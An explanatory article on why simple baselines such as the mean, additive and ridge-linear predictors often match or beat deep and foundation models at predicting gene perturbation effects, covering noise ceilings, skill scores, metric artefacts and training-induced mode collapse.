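# Why simple baselines often match or beat deep models on scientific prediction tasks, and how to check

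## What is a simple baseline, and what does it mean to beat one?

A baseline is a deliberately simple prediction method that a more complex model should beat to justify its complexity. Scientists increasingly predict measurements with large neural networks that cost a lot to train, but on a surprising number of tasks an average or a plain weighted sum does about as well. This has happened in biology, chemistry, forecasting, earth science, medicine and social science, though on some tasks the neural network is much more accurate.

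One clear example comes from cell biology. Biologists can turn a gene in a cell down or up, which they call a perturbation, and measure how thousands of other genes respond. They can't test every possible perturbation, so several teams have published neural networks to predict the results. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven of these networks with very simple baselines, and none of the seven beat the baselines. When two genes were changed at once, all seven made larger errors than a baseline that adds up the effects of the two separate changes.

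An AI system's score doesn't show, on its own, how well a trivial method would have done on the same task. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, reports a dataset on which a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the inputs, classified 99.1% of examples correctly. But 95.2% of the examples belonged to a single class, so a program that always predicted that class, whatever the input, would have scored about 95%.

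### The basic terms

In a prediction task, a program receives some inputs, such as the name of the gene that a biologist switched off, and has to estimate an outcome, such as the activity of every other gene. Researchers divide their cases into training data, from which the program learns, and held-out data, which they use only to measure how well the trained program predicts. Without this division, a program that had only memorized its training cases could appear to predict well. Holte gives an extreme example in which a medical dataset includes each patient's name. A rule that looks only at the name can classify the training cases perfectly and be useless for anybody else.

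A metric is the formula that turns predictions and outcomes into a score. Some metrics measure error, so lower is better. Mean squared error, for example, is the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. With correlation, higher is better. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions, so predictions that are always exactly half as large as the outcomes still correlate with them perfectly.

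A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. Fitting one means finding the weights that give the smallest squared error on the training data. With many inputs and few cases, those weights tend to fit noise, so statisticians often add a ridge penalty, which means minimising the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With a single input x and an outcome y, both measured from their averages, the best weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). At λ = 0 this is the ordinary fit. As λ grows, the weight shrinks towards zero and the prediction moves towards the average outcome.

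A deep model is a neural network with many layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. It can represent complicated relations, including cases where the effect of one input depends on another. Pretraining is a model's first, broad training, before anyone adapts it to a specific task, and a foundation model is a large, pretrained deep model. In cell biology, researchers hope that a model pretrained on millions of cells will have learned how genes relate to one another, and can then predict the effects of perturbations that nobody has tried.

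### Baselines from weak to strong

The weakest baseline assumes that a perturbation changes nothing, so it predicts the measurements of the unperturbed (control) cells. A model can do worse than this baseline even when its predictions are partly right. Under squared error, a predicted change in exactly the right direction still loses if it is more than twice the size of the true change.

The mean baseline predicts the average outcome of the training cases for every new case. In classification, the equivalent is to always predict the most common class. Most perturbations may share some general response, which the average captures, so a model can easily beat a baseline that predicts no change and still lose to the mean. When a model loses to the mean, what it learned about the differences between cases was too inaccurate to help. A model that makes nearly the same prediction for every case,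 a fault researchers call mode collapse, can at best roughly tie with the mean baseline.

For data that changes over time, another simple baseline is to predict that the next value will also be the same as the last one. Meteorologists call this persistence, and they call the long-run average climatology. A forecasting model that loses to persistence would have been more accurate if it had copied its most recent input. Whether persistence or climatology is the stronger baseline depends on how quickly things change. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, points out that a weighted blend of both is more accurate than either, and that forecasters had known this for about thirty years but it had little effect on how they scored their own forecasts.

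The choice of baseline can greatly affect how good a forecast looks. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, lists ten days of temperature forecasts and observations. Over the last nine days, the forecasts have a mean squared error of 7.1. Guessing 14 °C every day, which the guide takes as the long-run average, gives 31.4, and repeating the previous day's temperature gives 27.7. The best blend of the two gives 18.1, which is slightly optimistic because its weight was chosen using the same nine days. The same forecasts therefore cut the error by 77% relative to the long-run average, but by 61% relative to the blend.

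A sum of known effects is a stricter test of a model. To predict the measurement with genes A and B both perturbed, the additive baseline of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues adds the measurements with each perturbed alone and subtracts the control. If a third gene measures 5 in the control, 7 with A perturbed and 4 with B perturbed, the baseline predicts 7 + 4 − 5 = 6 with both perturbed. It uses no data on pairs. It cannot predict interactions, where two changes together have an effect that their separate effects would not lead one to expect, and predicting these is the main thing a deep model could contribute here. If the deep model loses, its departures from the sum made its predictions worse overall.

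The next baseline is a linear model with a ridge penalty. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used one with λ = 0.1 to predict the effects of perturbing genes absent from the training data. If a deep model does worse than this baseline, the curves and interactions that its extra layers can represent did not improve its predictions. The biology may still be nonlinear, with too few cases in the data for the model to learn the more complicated structure.

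The hardest baseline to beat is usually a well-tuned classical method, meaning one whose settings were chosen using data separate from the final test. A common choice is the random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. A random forest can also represent curves and interactions, so when a deep model loses to one, the data may well contain such structure, but the deep model has failed to capture it as well as a method that needs much less computation. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on six perturbation datasets in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*. A random forest that used a public catalogue of gene functions performed best overall, ahead of both the simplest linear models and the deep ones. They ran every method at its default settings, so tuning might change the order.

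This ranking can change. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a new deep model that did better than random forests, penalised linear regression and a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar training cases. On pairs of genes, the additive baseline remained competitive with the new model. A crude rule that suits the task can be harder to beat than a sophisticated general-purpose method, so it makes sense to compare a new model with whichever simple method predicts best. Murphy says forecasters generally agree on this, at least in principle.

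### The noise ceiling and the skill score

Whether a small improvement over the best simple method is disappointing depends on how much improvement was possible. The same experiment run twice gives somewhat different results, and no model can predict the random variation in a particular run. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given the measurement noise in the outcomes.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give a formula for the case where the metric is a correlation and researchers average n recordings of the same response:

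ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

Here S is the variance of the real signal and N is the variance of the noise in a single recording. If the two are equal, the ceiling for one recording is √(1/2), or about 0.71. Averaging four recordings raises it to about 0.89. A correlation of 0.70 is therefore close to the ceiling for single recordings but well below the ceiling for the averages.

Ceilings vary a great deal. *VEFill*, a paper on predicting how mutations affect proteins, estimates them for 139 protein domains (distinct sections of a protein) and gets values from 0.68 to 0.99. A correlation of 0.68 would be the best possible score on the noisiest domain but mediocre on the cleanest. When the metric is an error, the same limit is the lowest achievable value, which *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* calls a "noise floor".

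The skill score puts the three numbers together. It is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline that a model achieves:

skill score = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − ceiling error)

A skill score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, 1 means as good as the noise allows, and a negative score means worse than the baseline. Suppose the baseline has an error of 10, the model has an error of 9, and a replicate (a second run of the same experiment, used as the prediction) has an error of 8. If the replicate's error is the lowest any model could reach, the skill score is (10 − 9) / (10 − 8) = 0.5. The model has cut the error by only 10%, but that is half of the possible reduction. If the replicate's error were 2 instead, the same 10% cut would be an eighth of the possible reduction.

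*Diversity by Design* (2025) calibrates scores for perturbation models similarly, with the mean baseline as zero and a "technical duplicate", made from half the cells of the same perturbation, as the upper limit. A duplicate is a somewhat lenient limit because it contains its own noise, which a perfect model would not. If the errors in the example are mean squared errors and the two runs are equally noisy, half of the replicate's error of 8 comes from its own noise. A perfect model would therefore have an error of 4, and using that as the limit lowers the skill score from a half to (10 − 9) / (10 − 4), or one sixth.

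Weather forecasters generally use a version that leaves out the ceiling and measures progress towards a perfect forecast. On the numbers above, it would give 0.1. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a perfect forecast is often impossible because the observations it starts from are uncertain, so a low score can suggest room for improvement where there is none. He gives the version with the best attainable score in the denominator, but concedes that nobody knows that score for probability forecasts. Laboratory scientists are better placed to estimate it because they can repeat the experiment.

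Wheatcroft also shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. When two forecasting systems are equally good, the true skill of one over the other is zero, but under his assumptions the expected skill score from N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2). This bias is negligible with a hundred forecasts, at about −0.02, but with ten it is −0.25. Dividing by the gap between baseline and ceiling can also make the score unstable. If the gap is tiny, small measurement errors can change the score greatly, and the right conclusion is that the task leaves almost no room to improve on the baseline.

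### An argument older than deep learning

Computer scientists and statisticians debated this decades ago. Holte compared C4, then a leading program for growing decision trees, with rules that used a single attribute, on sixteen commonly used datasets. Over 25 random splits of each dataset, the one-attribute rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate. Two datasets, on chess endgames and soybeans, accounted for much of that gap, which was 3.1 points on the other fourteen. Holte concluded that a complex rule is justified only if it is correspondingly more accurate. He granted that some problems are hard, and gave protein structure as the best-known example. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) compared linear discriminant analysis, a linear method from 1936, with the best published result he could find for each of ten randomly selected datasets.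 The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always predicting the most common class. (This is a skill score that uses the best known result as the ceiling.) Hand argued that the small remaining improvement would often vanish in use, because real populations change and real labels contain mistakes, and that much of the supposed progress might therefore be an illusion.

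*Comment* (Friedman, 2006), a reply to Hand, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. On more than half of the datasets, the linear method's error rate was at least 45% higher than the best method's. On one dataset, the linear method made nearly six times as many mistakes (8.3% against 1.4%), yet by Hand's measure it had captured 91% of the available gain. Friedman wrote that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much, and that he had yet to see a problem where costs followed Hand's percentage. In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) agreed that the field had made substantial advances and that a ratio of error rates might suit the zip code case, where he imagined the data change little over time.

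## Do deep models predict the effects of gene perturbations better than averages and sums?

The best-known deep models do not predict the effects of gene perturbations better than averages and sums. Some newer ones do, mostly on larger datasets and using databases of gene interactions.

### The experiment and the first models

Biologists perturb genes with CRISPR, a molecular tool that can target a chosen gene. One version turns the gene down and another turns it up. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers perturb many thousands of cells at once, targeting different genes in different cells, and then sequence each cell's RNA. The amount of RNA from a gene, known as its expression, shows how active the gene is. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. Instead, they average all the cells that had the same perturbation and compare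 that average with the control cells.

Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. According to Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge*, that makes nearly 200 million possible pairs, far too many to test.

*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2023) presented a deep model that predicts the effects of single and paired perturbations. GEARS represents each gene and each perturbation by a list of numbers, called an embedding. It also contains one network that links genes whose expression tends to rise and fall together, and another that links genes with similar entries in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions. GEARS can use related genes to predict the effects of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed before. For single genes absent from the training data, Roohani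 and colleagues reported errors 30–50% lower than the alternatives, measured on only the 20 genes that changed most. For pairs, they reported that GEARS was over 40% more precise at identifying four of five kinds of interaction.

The alternatives for single genes were the assumption that nothing changes, a linear method that spreads a perturbation's effect along an inferred gene network, and an older deep model called CPA. They did not include the mean baseline. CPA was also a weak comparison, because it can predict the effects of new combinations only when researchers have already perturbed each gene individually.

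scGPT and scFoundation are foundation models whose pretraining used more than ten million cells each. Their developers then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on perturbation data. As Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, scGPT marks the perturbed gene with an extra input, while scFoundation passes its gene embeddings to GEARS, which makes the prediction. Both sets of developers claimed that their model could predict the effects of perturbing genes it had never seen perturbed.

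### Two genes at once

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested these four models and three other foundation models (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), which they adapted to the task by adding a linear output step. For pairs of genes, they used data from Norman and colleagues, who had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together in K562 leukaemia cells. They trained the models on the data for all 100 single genes and 62 randomly chosen pairs, and held out the other 62 pairs. They did this five times with different random splits.

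For each measured gene, the additive baseline is:

predicted y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

The expression values are logarithms, so adding effects roughly means multiplying the changes in expression. If A doubles a gene's expression and B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. The deep models also had 62 pairs to learn from, which the rule did not use.

All seven models did worse than this rule when scored by the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 genes most active in control cells. They also did worse on other sets of genes and when scored by correlation.

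A model could have a higher overall error than the baselines and still be useful if it found the interactions. Suppose a gene's expression is 5.0 in the control, 6.0 with A perturbed and 5.5 with B perturbed. The rule predicts 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5. If the observed value is 6.2, the two perturbations together raised expression by 1.2 instead of the expected 1.5. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues call this a buffering interaction. An observed value of 6.9 would be a synergistic interaction, a larger change than expected. A value of 4.8 would be an opposite interaction, since each perturbation alone raised expression and the two together lowered it.

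Such a gap counts as an interaction only if it is too large to be noise. Most of the gaps formed a narrow peak around zero, which the researchers used to estimate the size of the noise. They found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones (124 pairs times 1,000 measured genes), or about 4%. Buffering interactions made up 2.3% of all the values and synergistic ones 0.6%, and none were opposite. In the remaining interactions, the two single perturbations had pushed the gene in different directions.

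To test whether the models could find these interactions, the researchers counted a predicted interaction wherever a model's prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold. They varied the threshold and compared how many true interactions each model found for a given share of false alarms. None of the models did better than the baseline that predicts no change.

That baseline is surprisingly strong, given that it contains no information about interactions. In the example above, it predicts 5.0, which is 1.5 below the additive prediction of 6.5. This difference is the size of the expected combined effect, so the baseline flags the genes with the largest expected effects and implies that the true effect will be smaller than the sum. That is often right, because most interactions in these data are buffering.

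The deep models also mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and when they did they were usually wrong. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary from one perturbation to another, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real data. Two haemoglobin genes often appeared among the top predicted interactions because most of the models predicted almost no change for them, even though the individual perturbations affected them strongly. So these models failed to predict interactions partly because of something close to mode collapse.

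### Genes absent from the training data

When a gene has never been perturbed, there is no known effect to add. For this harder task, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three datasets in which other researchers had turned single genes down. Two came from Replogle and colleagues, who used K562 cells and a line of retinal cells called RPE1, and the third came from Adamson and colleagues, who used K562 cells. One baseline was the mean of the training perturbations. The other was a linear model:

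Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

- **Y** is the table of training data, with one row for each measured gene and one column for each perturbation.
- **b** holds the average of each row. Used alone, it is the mean baseline.
- **G** describes each measured gene with ten numbers. The researchers obtained them with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how genes vary together across the training perturbations.
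- **P** describes each perturbation with ten numbers. These are simply the row of G that belongs to the perturbed gene. (The small T means that the table is turned on its side so that the multiplication works.)
- **W** is a ten-by-ten table of weights. Fitting the model means choosing these 100 weights, with a small ridge penalty.

For measured gene i and perturbation j, the prediction is bᵢ + Σ Gᵢₖ Wₖₗ Pⱼₗ, summed over k and l from 1 to 10. Each weight Wₖₗ sets how strongly feature l of the perturbed gene affects measured genes that have feature k. If all the weights are zero, the model predicts the mean. The model can predict a new perturbation only if the perturbed gene is one of the measured genes, because its features are taken from its row in G. The additive rule is a special case in which G holds the single-perturbation data, P marks which genes are perturbed, W is the identity matrix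 and b is minus the control.

No deep model was consistently better than either the mean or the linear model. The test left out CPA because it cannot predict the effects of perturbing unseen genes, and scFoundation because it needs measurements of a fixed set of genes, many of which were missing from these datasets.

The researchers then tested whether the deep models had learned anything useful in training. In the linear model, they used gene embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation as G, and perturbation embeddings from GEARS as P. With these, the linear model did as well as or better than the full scGPT and GEARS, so the rest of those two networks added nothing to what a linear model could get from the embeddings. The linear model with scGPT or scFoundation embeddings also beat the mean baseline. But it did not consistently beat the linear model that got its embeddings from the training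 data, which suggests that pretraining on millions of ordinary cells had contributed little.

Pretraining on perturbation data helped much more. When the researchers took P from Replogle's experiments in the other cell line, the linear model consistently beat everything else. This is an easier problem, because somebody has already perturbed the gene, though in different cells. The advantage was greatest for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell lines. The result still suggests that more perturbation experiments would improve prediction more than data from more unperturbed cells.

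Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues list several limitations. They used only four datasets, chosen because the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used them. They describe the cells as coming from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's developers had excluded from pretraining because such cells carry many mutations. They did not remove perturbations that might have failed to change their target gene. They mostly ran the models at default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days, so longer or more careful training might have improved the results. They also asked the models' developers to review the study's code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA less accurate, so the researchers kept the original version.

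### What other teams found

Csendes and colleagues at the biotechnology company Turbine compared scGPT and scFoundation with the mean baseline and with random forests. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and observed changes from the control, a metric called Pearson delta.

| Dataset | Mean baseline | scGPT | scFoundation | Random forest with scGPT embeddings | Random forest with Gene Ontology |
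|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamson | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.727 | 0.739 |
| Norman | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.459 | 0.583 | 0.586 |
| Replogle K562 | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.269 | 0.421 | 0.480 |
| Replogle RPE1 | 0.628 | 0.596 | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.648 |

The mean baseline beat both foundation models on all four datasets, though its lead over scGPT on the Norman data was negligible. scGPT's embeddings again worked better in a simpler method than in scGPT itself. The random forest with Gene Ontology features beat the mean on all four datasets, so the mean leaves much room for improvement. The random forest's lead was largest on the Replogle K562 data, where different perturbations had fairly different effects. The median correlation between the effects of two perturbations was 0.117 there, compared with 0.662 in the Adamson data, where the average is hard to improve on.

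Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer trained GEARS and scGPT ten times each on three datasets for *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). On Pearson delta, the mean baseline beat both models on every dataset, by an average of 0.07 over GEARS and 0.10 over scGPT. When they counted only the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT beat the mean on two of the three datasets.

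One of those 20 genes is often the target itself, and predicting that a gene will be less active after CRISPR has turned it down doesn't require a neural network. Wong and colleagues therefore added this knowledge to the mean. Their "CRISPR-informed mean" predicts zero for a target that CRISPR turns down, twice the average for a target that it turns up, and the ordinary mean for every other gene. This baseline also matched or beat scGPT on the 20 genes, though GEARS stayed slightly ahead on the Norman data. Wong and colleagues don't think it is good enough for most drug discovery, since it contains nothing about how one gene affects another. They argue that, for this reason, a model that loses to it deserves little confidence.

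They also tested whether pretraining helped by fine-tuning one copy of scGPT from its pretrained weights and another from random weights. The two differed by 0.004 on Pearson delta, a gap that chance could easily produce. A version without the transformer, the part of the network that relates genes to one another, did about as well and trained roughly 20 times faster.

Kernfeld, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a platform for testing such methods in *A systematic comparison of computational methods for expression forecasting*, and were among the first to propose the mean as a baseline. They found that the mean or median of the training responses predicted a new perturbation better than GEARS did, according to *TxPert* (Wenkel, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The pattern has held since then. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline outperformed every deep variant tested on Replogle's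 data. Researchers also dispute whether the metrics favour averages. *Systema*, which presents a framework to address this problem, reports that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

### Deep models that do beat the baselines

Some comparisons are more favourable to deep learning. *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models*, which covers nine models and 17 datasets, reports that foundation models frequently outperform simpler methods, though their predictions tend to converge on population averages. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites the many negative benchmarks and some more positive recent ones, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

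*The Delta Gap* tested a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a new perturbation's effects by copying the measured effects of the most similar training perturbations. The method scored 0.211 when it used GEARS's predictions to choose the similar perturbations, and 0.592 when it used the new perturbation's true effects. This suggests that the training data contained much of what a good prediction needs, and that the difficult part was knowing which known genes the new gene would behave like. Databases of gene relationships are an obvious place to look for that information.

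TxPert, the deep model that Wenkel and colleagues developed at Valence Labs and the drug company Recursion, relies heavily on such databases. It is fairly small, with 8 million parameters, and combines up to four networks of gene relationships, two of them public and two from Recursion's experiments. To predict the effect of an unseen gene, it passes information between neighbouring genes in these networks. Wenkel and colleagues trained it on more than 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines. TxPert beat the mean baseline in all four, while GEARS fell below the mean. On pairs of genes in the Norman data, TxPert beat the additive rule on Pearson delta. Its accuracy fell steadily as Wenkel and colleagues randomly rewired more of one public network, so the model was using the biological information.

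They also split the held-out cells for each perturbation into two halves and measured how well one half predicted the other. In two of the four cell lines, TxPert was about as accurate as this replicate. That is impressive, but the replicate is a somewhat lenient standard, and TxPert was much further behind it on a test of whether each prediction resembled the correct perturbation more than the others. A test by an independent team would be stronger evidence, because Wenkel and colleagues tuned several versions of TxPert and reported the best one for each task.

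Miladinovic, Höppe and colleagues (2025), in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, trained a deep model on the pooled results of many perturbation experiments. It beat GEARS, CPA, the no-change baseline and CatBoost. They gave CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, embeddings from several sources. They do not list the mean or the additive rule among their methods, but CatBoost is a serious competitor, given how well random forests did for Csendes and colleagues. The deep model also improved with more perturbation data, which fits the finding that pretraining on perturbations is what helps.

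The largest comparison so far comes from GenBio AI, a company that develops biological foundation models. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 600 models, most of which used a nearest-neighbour method to find similar genes based on embeddings from various sources. On the 105 single-gene perturbations in Norman's data, they saw the same negative trend as earlier studies. But on a much larger dataset, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, the choice of embedding made a large and consistent difference.

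The best embeddings came from the interactome, the network of known interactions between genes and their proteins. In K562 cells, the best one closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline and the estimated experimental error, which is a skill score of 0.77. The ten best embeddings all used existing biological knowledge, such as interaction databases or written descriptions of genes. scGPT's embeddings, learned from cell data alone, did better than a simple principal component analysis but worse than these ten.

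This agrees with Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues more than the title suggests. Cole and colleagues count embeddings of an interaction database as foundation models, and they turned embeddings into predictions with a method about as simple as the baselines in the earlier studies. More elaborate generative networks, two of which needed about 1,000 hours of GPU time each, did not improve the predictions, and GEARS didn't beat the simple method either.

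Deep learning did help combine sources. Cole and colleagues trained a network that merged all the embeddings, and it beat the best single embedding in all four cell lines. In K562 and Jurkat cells, its error was as low as the estimated experimental error. In the other two lines, it closed 86% and 53% of the gap between an uninformed prediction and that limit. For drugs, no embedding convincingly beat the simple controls at predicting how much each gene would change. Drugs often act on several proteins at once, and databases contain less information about how they do so.

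Simple methods also remain strong at predicting a known perturbation in a new type of cell, a separate problem that the Virtual Cell Challenge has tested in open competition. The deep model in *OCCAM* (2026) came first in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 once simple baselines were included. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, report that a linear model did better in unseen cell lines than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, studied how immune cells respond to interferon, a signalling protein. A deep model called scGen predicted the average response of an unseen cell type better than a baseline that adds the same average change to every type. Almost all of that advantage came from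 predicting the size of the response more accurately. When Sun and colleagues scaled the average change for each cell type, using a single feature of its untreated cells, the baseline matched scGen.

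## Did the way predictions were scored decide that result?

The scoring partly decided that result. The usual metrics overrate a baseline that predicts the average, and some deep models beat that baseline on metrics designed to prevent this. But their advantage is often small, and one team that used similar metrics found that deep models often still had no meaningful advantage. The way errors are averaged also explains little of the deep models' failure to predict interactions.

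### A shift that all perturbations share

Many perturbations change cells in partly the same way. They may put the cell under stress, for example, or stop it from dividing. Suppose researchers measure four genes, and every perturbation changes them by (2, −2, 1, −1) relative to the control. Perturbation A also has a specific effect of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and perturbation B has the opposite specific effect. The full responses are:

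- **A:** (2.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5)
- **B:** (1.5, −2.5, 1.5, −0.5)

The mean baseline predicts (2, −2, 1, −1) for both A and B. Its correlation with each is 10/√(10 × 11), or 0.95, so its Pearson delta is almost perfect although it predicts no difference between them. Even a model that swapped the two, predicting B's response for A and A's for B, would score 0.82. If the shared shift were a quarter of the size, the mean baseline would score only 0.62, though its errors on the specific effects would be the same.

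Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the control removes the shared part. The mean baseline then predicts no change, and the model that mixed up A and B scores −1.

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues measured the shared shift in ten real datasets using the cosine similarity between each perturbation's effect and the average effect, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.41 overall, 0.50 in the Norman data and 0.76 in the Adamson data. These two experiments targeted genes from particular biological processes, so their similar effects aren't surprising. In the Replogle RPE1 data, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. The researchers think this is because many perturbations damage the chromosomes, and RPE1 cells tend to stop dividing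 in response.

Across the ten datasets, the size of the shared shift correlated 0.95 with GEARS's score on Pearson delta and 0.91 with scGPT's, so a high score mostly reflected a large shared shift in the dataset. When the researchers measured changes from the average perturbation instead, every method scored poorly on unseen single genes, and scGPT came first only marginally. Still, scGPT's predictions could partly distinguish perturbations that make chromosomes unstable from those that don't, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

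A shared shift can also come from noise. Researchers calculate each change by subtracting the same control average, so any random error in that average appears in every change. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues) tested this by removing control cells from the Norman and Replogle datasets. The fewer control cells remained, the better the mean baseline tended to score on Pearson delta.

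The shared shift explains why the mean baseline scores so well, but not why deep models score worse. A deep model can learn the shared shift too, and would beat the mean if it also predicted even some of the specific effects correctly. In *Systema*, simple baselines also did about as well as deep models on root mean squared error, which does not use the control as a reference. The main metric used by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the distance between predicted and observed expression, does not use the control as a reference either.

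### Thousands of genes that barely change

A prediction of no change can score well on the usual error metrics because they count all genes equally, and most perturbations strongly affect only a few. Suppose a perturbation changes 25 out of 8,192 genes by one unit each and has no effect on the rest. A prediction of no change has a total squared error of 25. A model that gets all 25 genes exactly right, but is wrong by 0.06 on each of the others, has a total of 8,167 × 0.06², or about 29, so it scores worse than the prediction of no change.

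This makes it easy to score well on weak perturbations. *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models* reports that models often got high scores on them by reproducing the unperturbed cell, without predicting the response.

In the Replogle data, Mejia and colleagues found that their technical duplicate did worse on ordinary squared error than both the mean baseline and the control. The duplicate was made from half of a perturbation's cells, so it was a real measurement of the right perturbation and should have been an excellent prediction. But each half contained only 32 cells, so its average was noisy, and small errors on thousands of unaffected genes outweighed the accurate information about the affected ones. Squared error measured the total error correctly but was not a good measure of whether a prediction contained the right biology.

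They proposed a weighted squared error instead:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (observedᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

The weights wᵢ add up to one and are largest for genes whose response to this perturbation differs most from their response to the others. To calculate them, the researchers give each gene a statistical score for that difference, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, and square them. A gene with a rescaled score of 0.1 therefore gets only 1% of the weight of the top-scoring gene. These weights restored a sensible order, with the technical duplicate first, the mean baseline second and the control last.

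They also proposed a weighted R², which compares the weighted error with how much the true effects vary between genes. It measures each effect as a difference from the average of all perturbed cells, so a model that predicts that average for every perturbation cannot score above zero.

### Why training pushes models towards the average

Squared error is also a common training objective, and it gives an uncertain model good reason to predict the average. Suppose that, given everything the model knows, the outcome has an average of m and a variance of V. The expected squared error of a prediction p is:

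V + (p − m)²

Expected squared error is lowest when the prediction p equals the mean outcome m. For example, suppose a gene's expression will go up by 1 or down by 1, and the model's inputs give no indication of which. Predicting 0 always gives a squared error of 1. Predicting +1 gives a squared error of 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. A guess of +1 or −1 has a lower expected squared error than 0 only if it is right more than 75% of the time.

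If a model can't distinguish between perturbations, it gets the lowest squared error by predicting something close to their average each time. This is called mode collapse, and training more thoroughly on the same objective would not necessarily fix it.

A correct assumption doesn't always improve predictions either. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a 2025 benchmark in the journal *Genome Biology*, compares a model that correctly assumes a perturbation affects a gene with one that wrongly assumes it doesn't. The first model has to estimate the effect from noisy data, which adds σ²/n to its expected error, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of perturbed samples. The second model ignores the effect, which adds β², where β is the true effect. With an effect of 0.2, a noise variance of 1 and 16 samples, estimating the effect adds 0.0625 and ignoring it adds 0.04, so the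 wrong model predicts better. Scoring only genes that respond strongly can reverse the result, because β is larger for them.

If the training objective causes mode collapse, a different objective should reduce it. Mejia and colleagues tested this by retraining GEARS to minimise the weighted error. Its median weighted R² for unseen pairs in the Norman data rose from −0.068 with ordinary squared error to 0.555, close to the technical duplicate's score. A model will do better on a metric similar to its training objective, but GEARS also improved on ordinary correlation across the genes most specific to each perturbation. Its predictions also varied much more between perturbations, as the real responses do.

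The improvement was smaller for genes that nobody had perturbed before. For those genes, the retrained GEARS beat the mean baseline when the researchers looked only at the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes. *Needles in the Haystack* (2026) reports that similar retraining improved several families of models on independent metrics.

I think this is the most important of the three mechanisms, because it concerns the models themselves and not only their scores.

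 A better metric makes mode collapse easier to see, but only better training or better data can fix it.

### Metrics on which an average scores badly

One solution is to check whether a model's predictions distinguish one perturbation from another. Wu, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *PerturBench*, introduced a rank metric that does this. For each perturbation, they compare its observed response with the predictions for all perturbations:

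rank = (number of other predictions at least as close to the observed response) / (number of other perturbations)

A perfect model scores 0, and random predictions average 0.5. Wu and colleagues tested the metric on a dataset of 188 drugs and three cell lines. The models had to predict a drug's effect in one cell line after training on its effects in the other two. As a control, the researchers included a network that received the cell line but not the drug, so it could not distinguish between drugs.

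| Model | Root mean squared error | Rank metric |
|---|---|---|
| Network that does not receive the drug | 0.023 | 0.50 |
| SAMS-VAE (a deep model) | 0.023 | 0.17 |
| CPA | 0.020 | 0.16 |
| Latent additive (a small neural network) | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| Linear model | 0.030 | 0.27 |

The network without drug information had the same error as SAMS-VAE, but its rank was at chance level, so the two would have looked equally good if judged by error alone. The linear model did worse than the neural networks that were given drug information, so this test supports some use of deep learning, but not complicated designs. The latent additive network, which adds an encoding of the drug to an encoding of the cell, did about as well as the published models, and CPA's rank improved to 0.10 when Wu and colleagues removed one of its main components.

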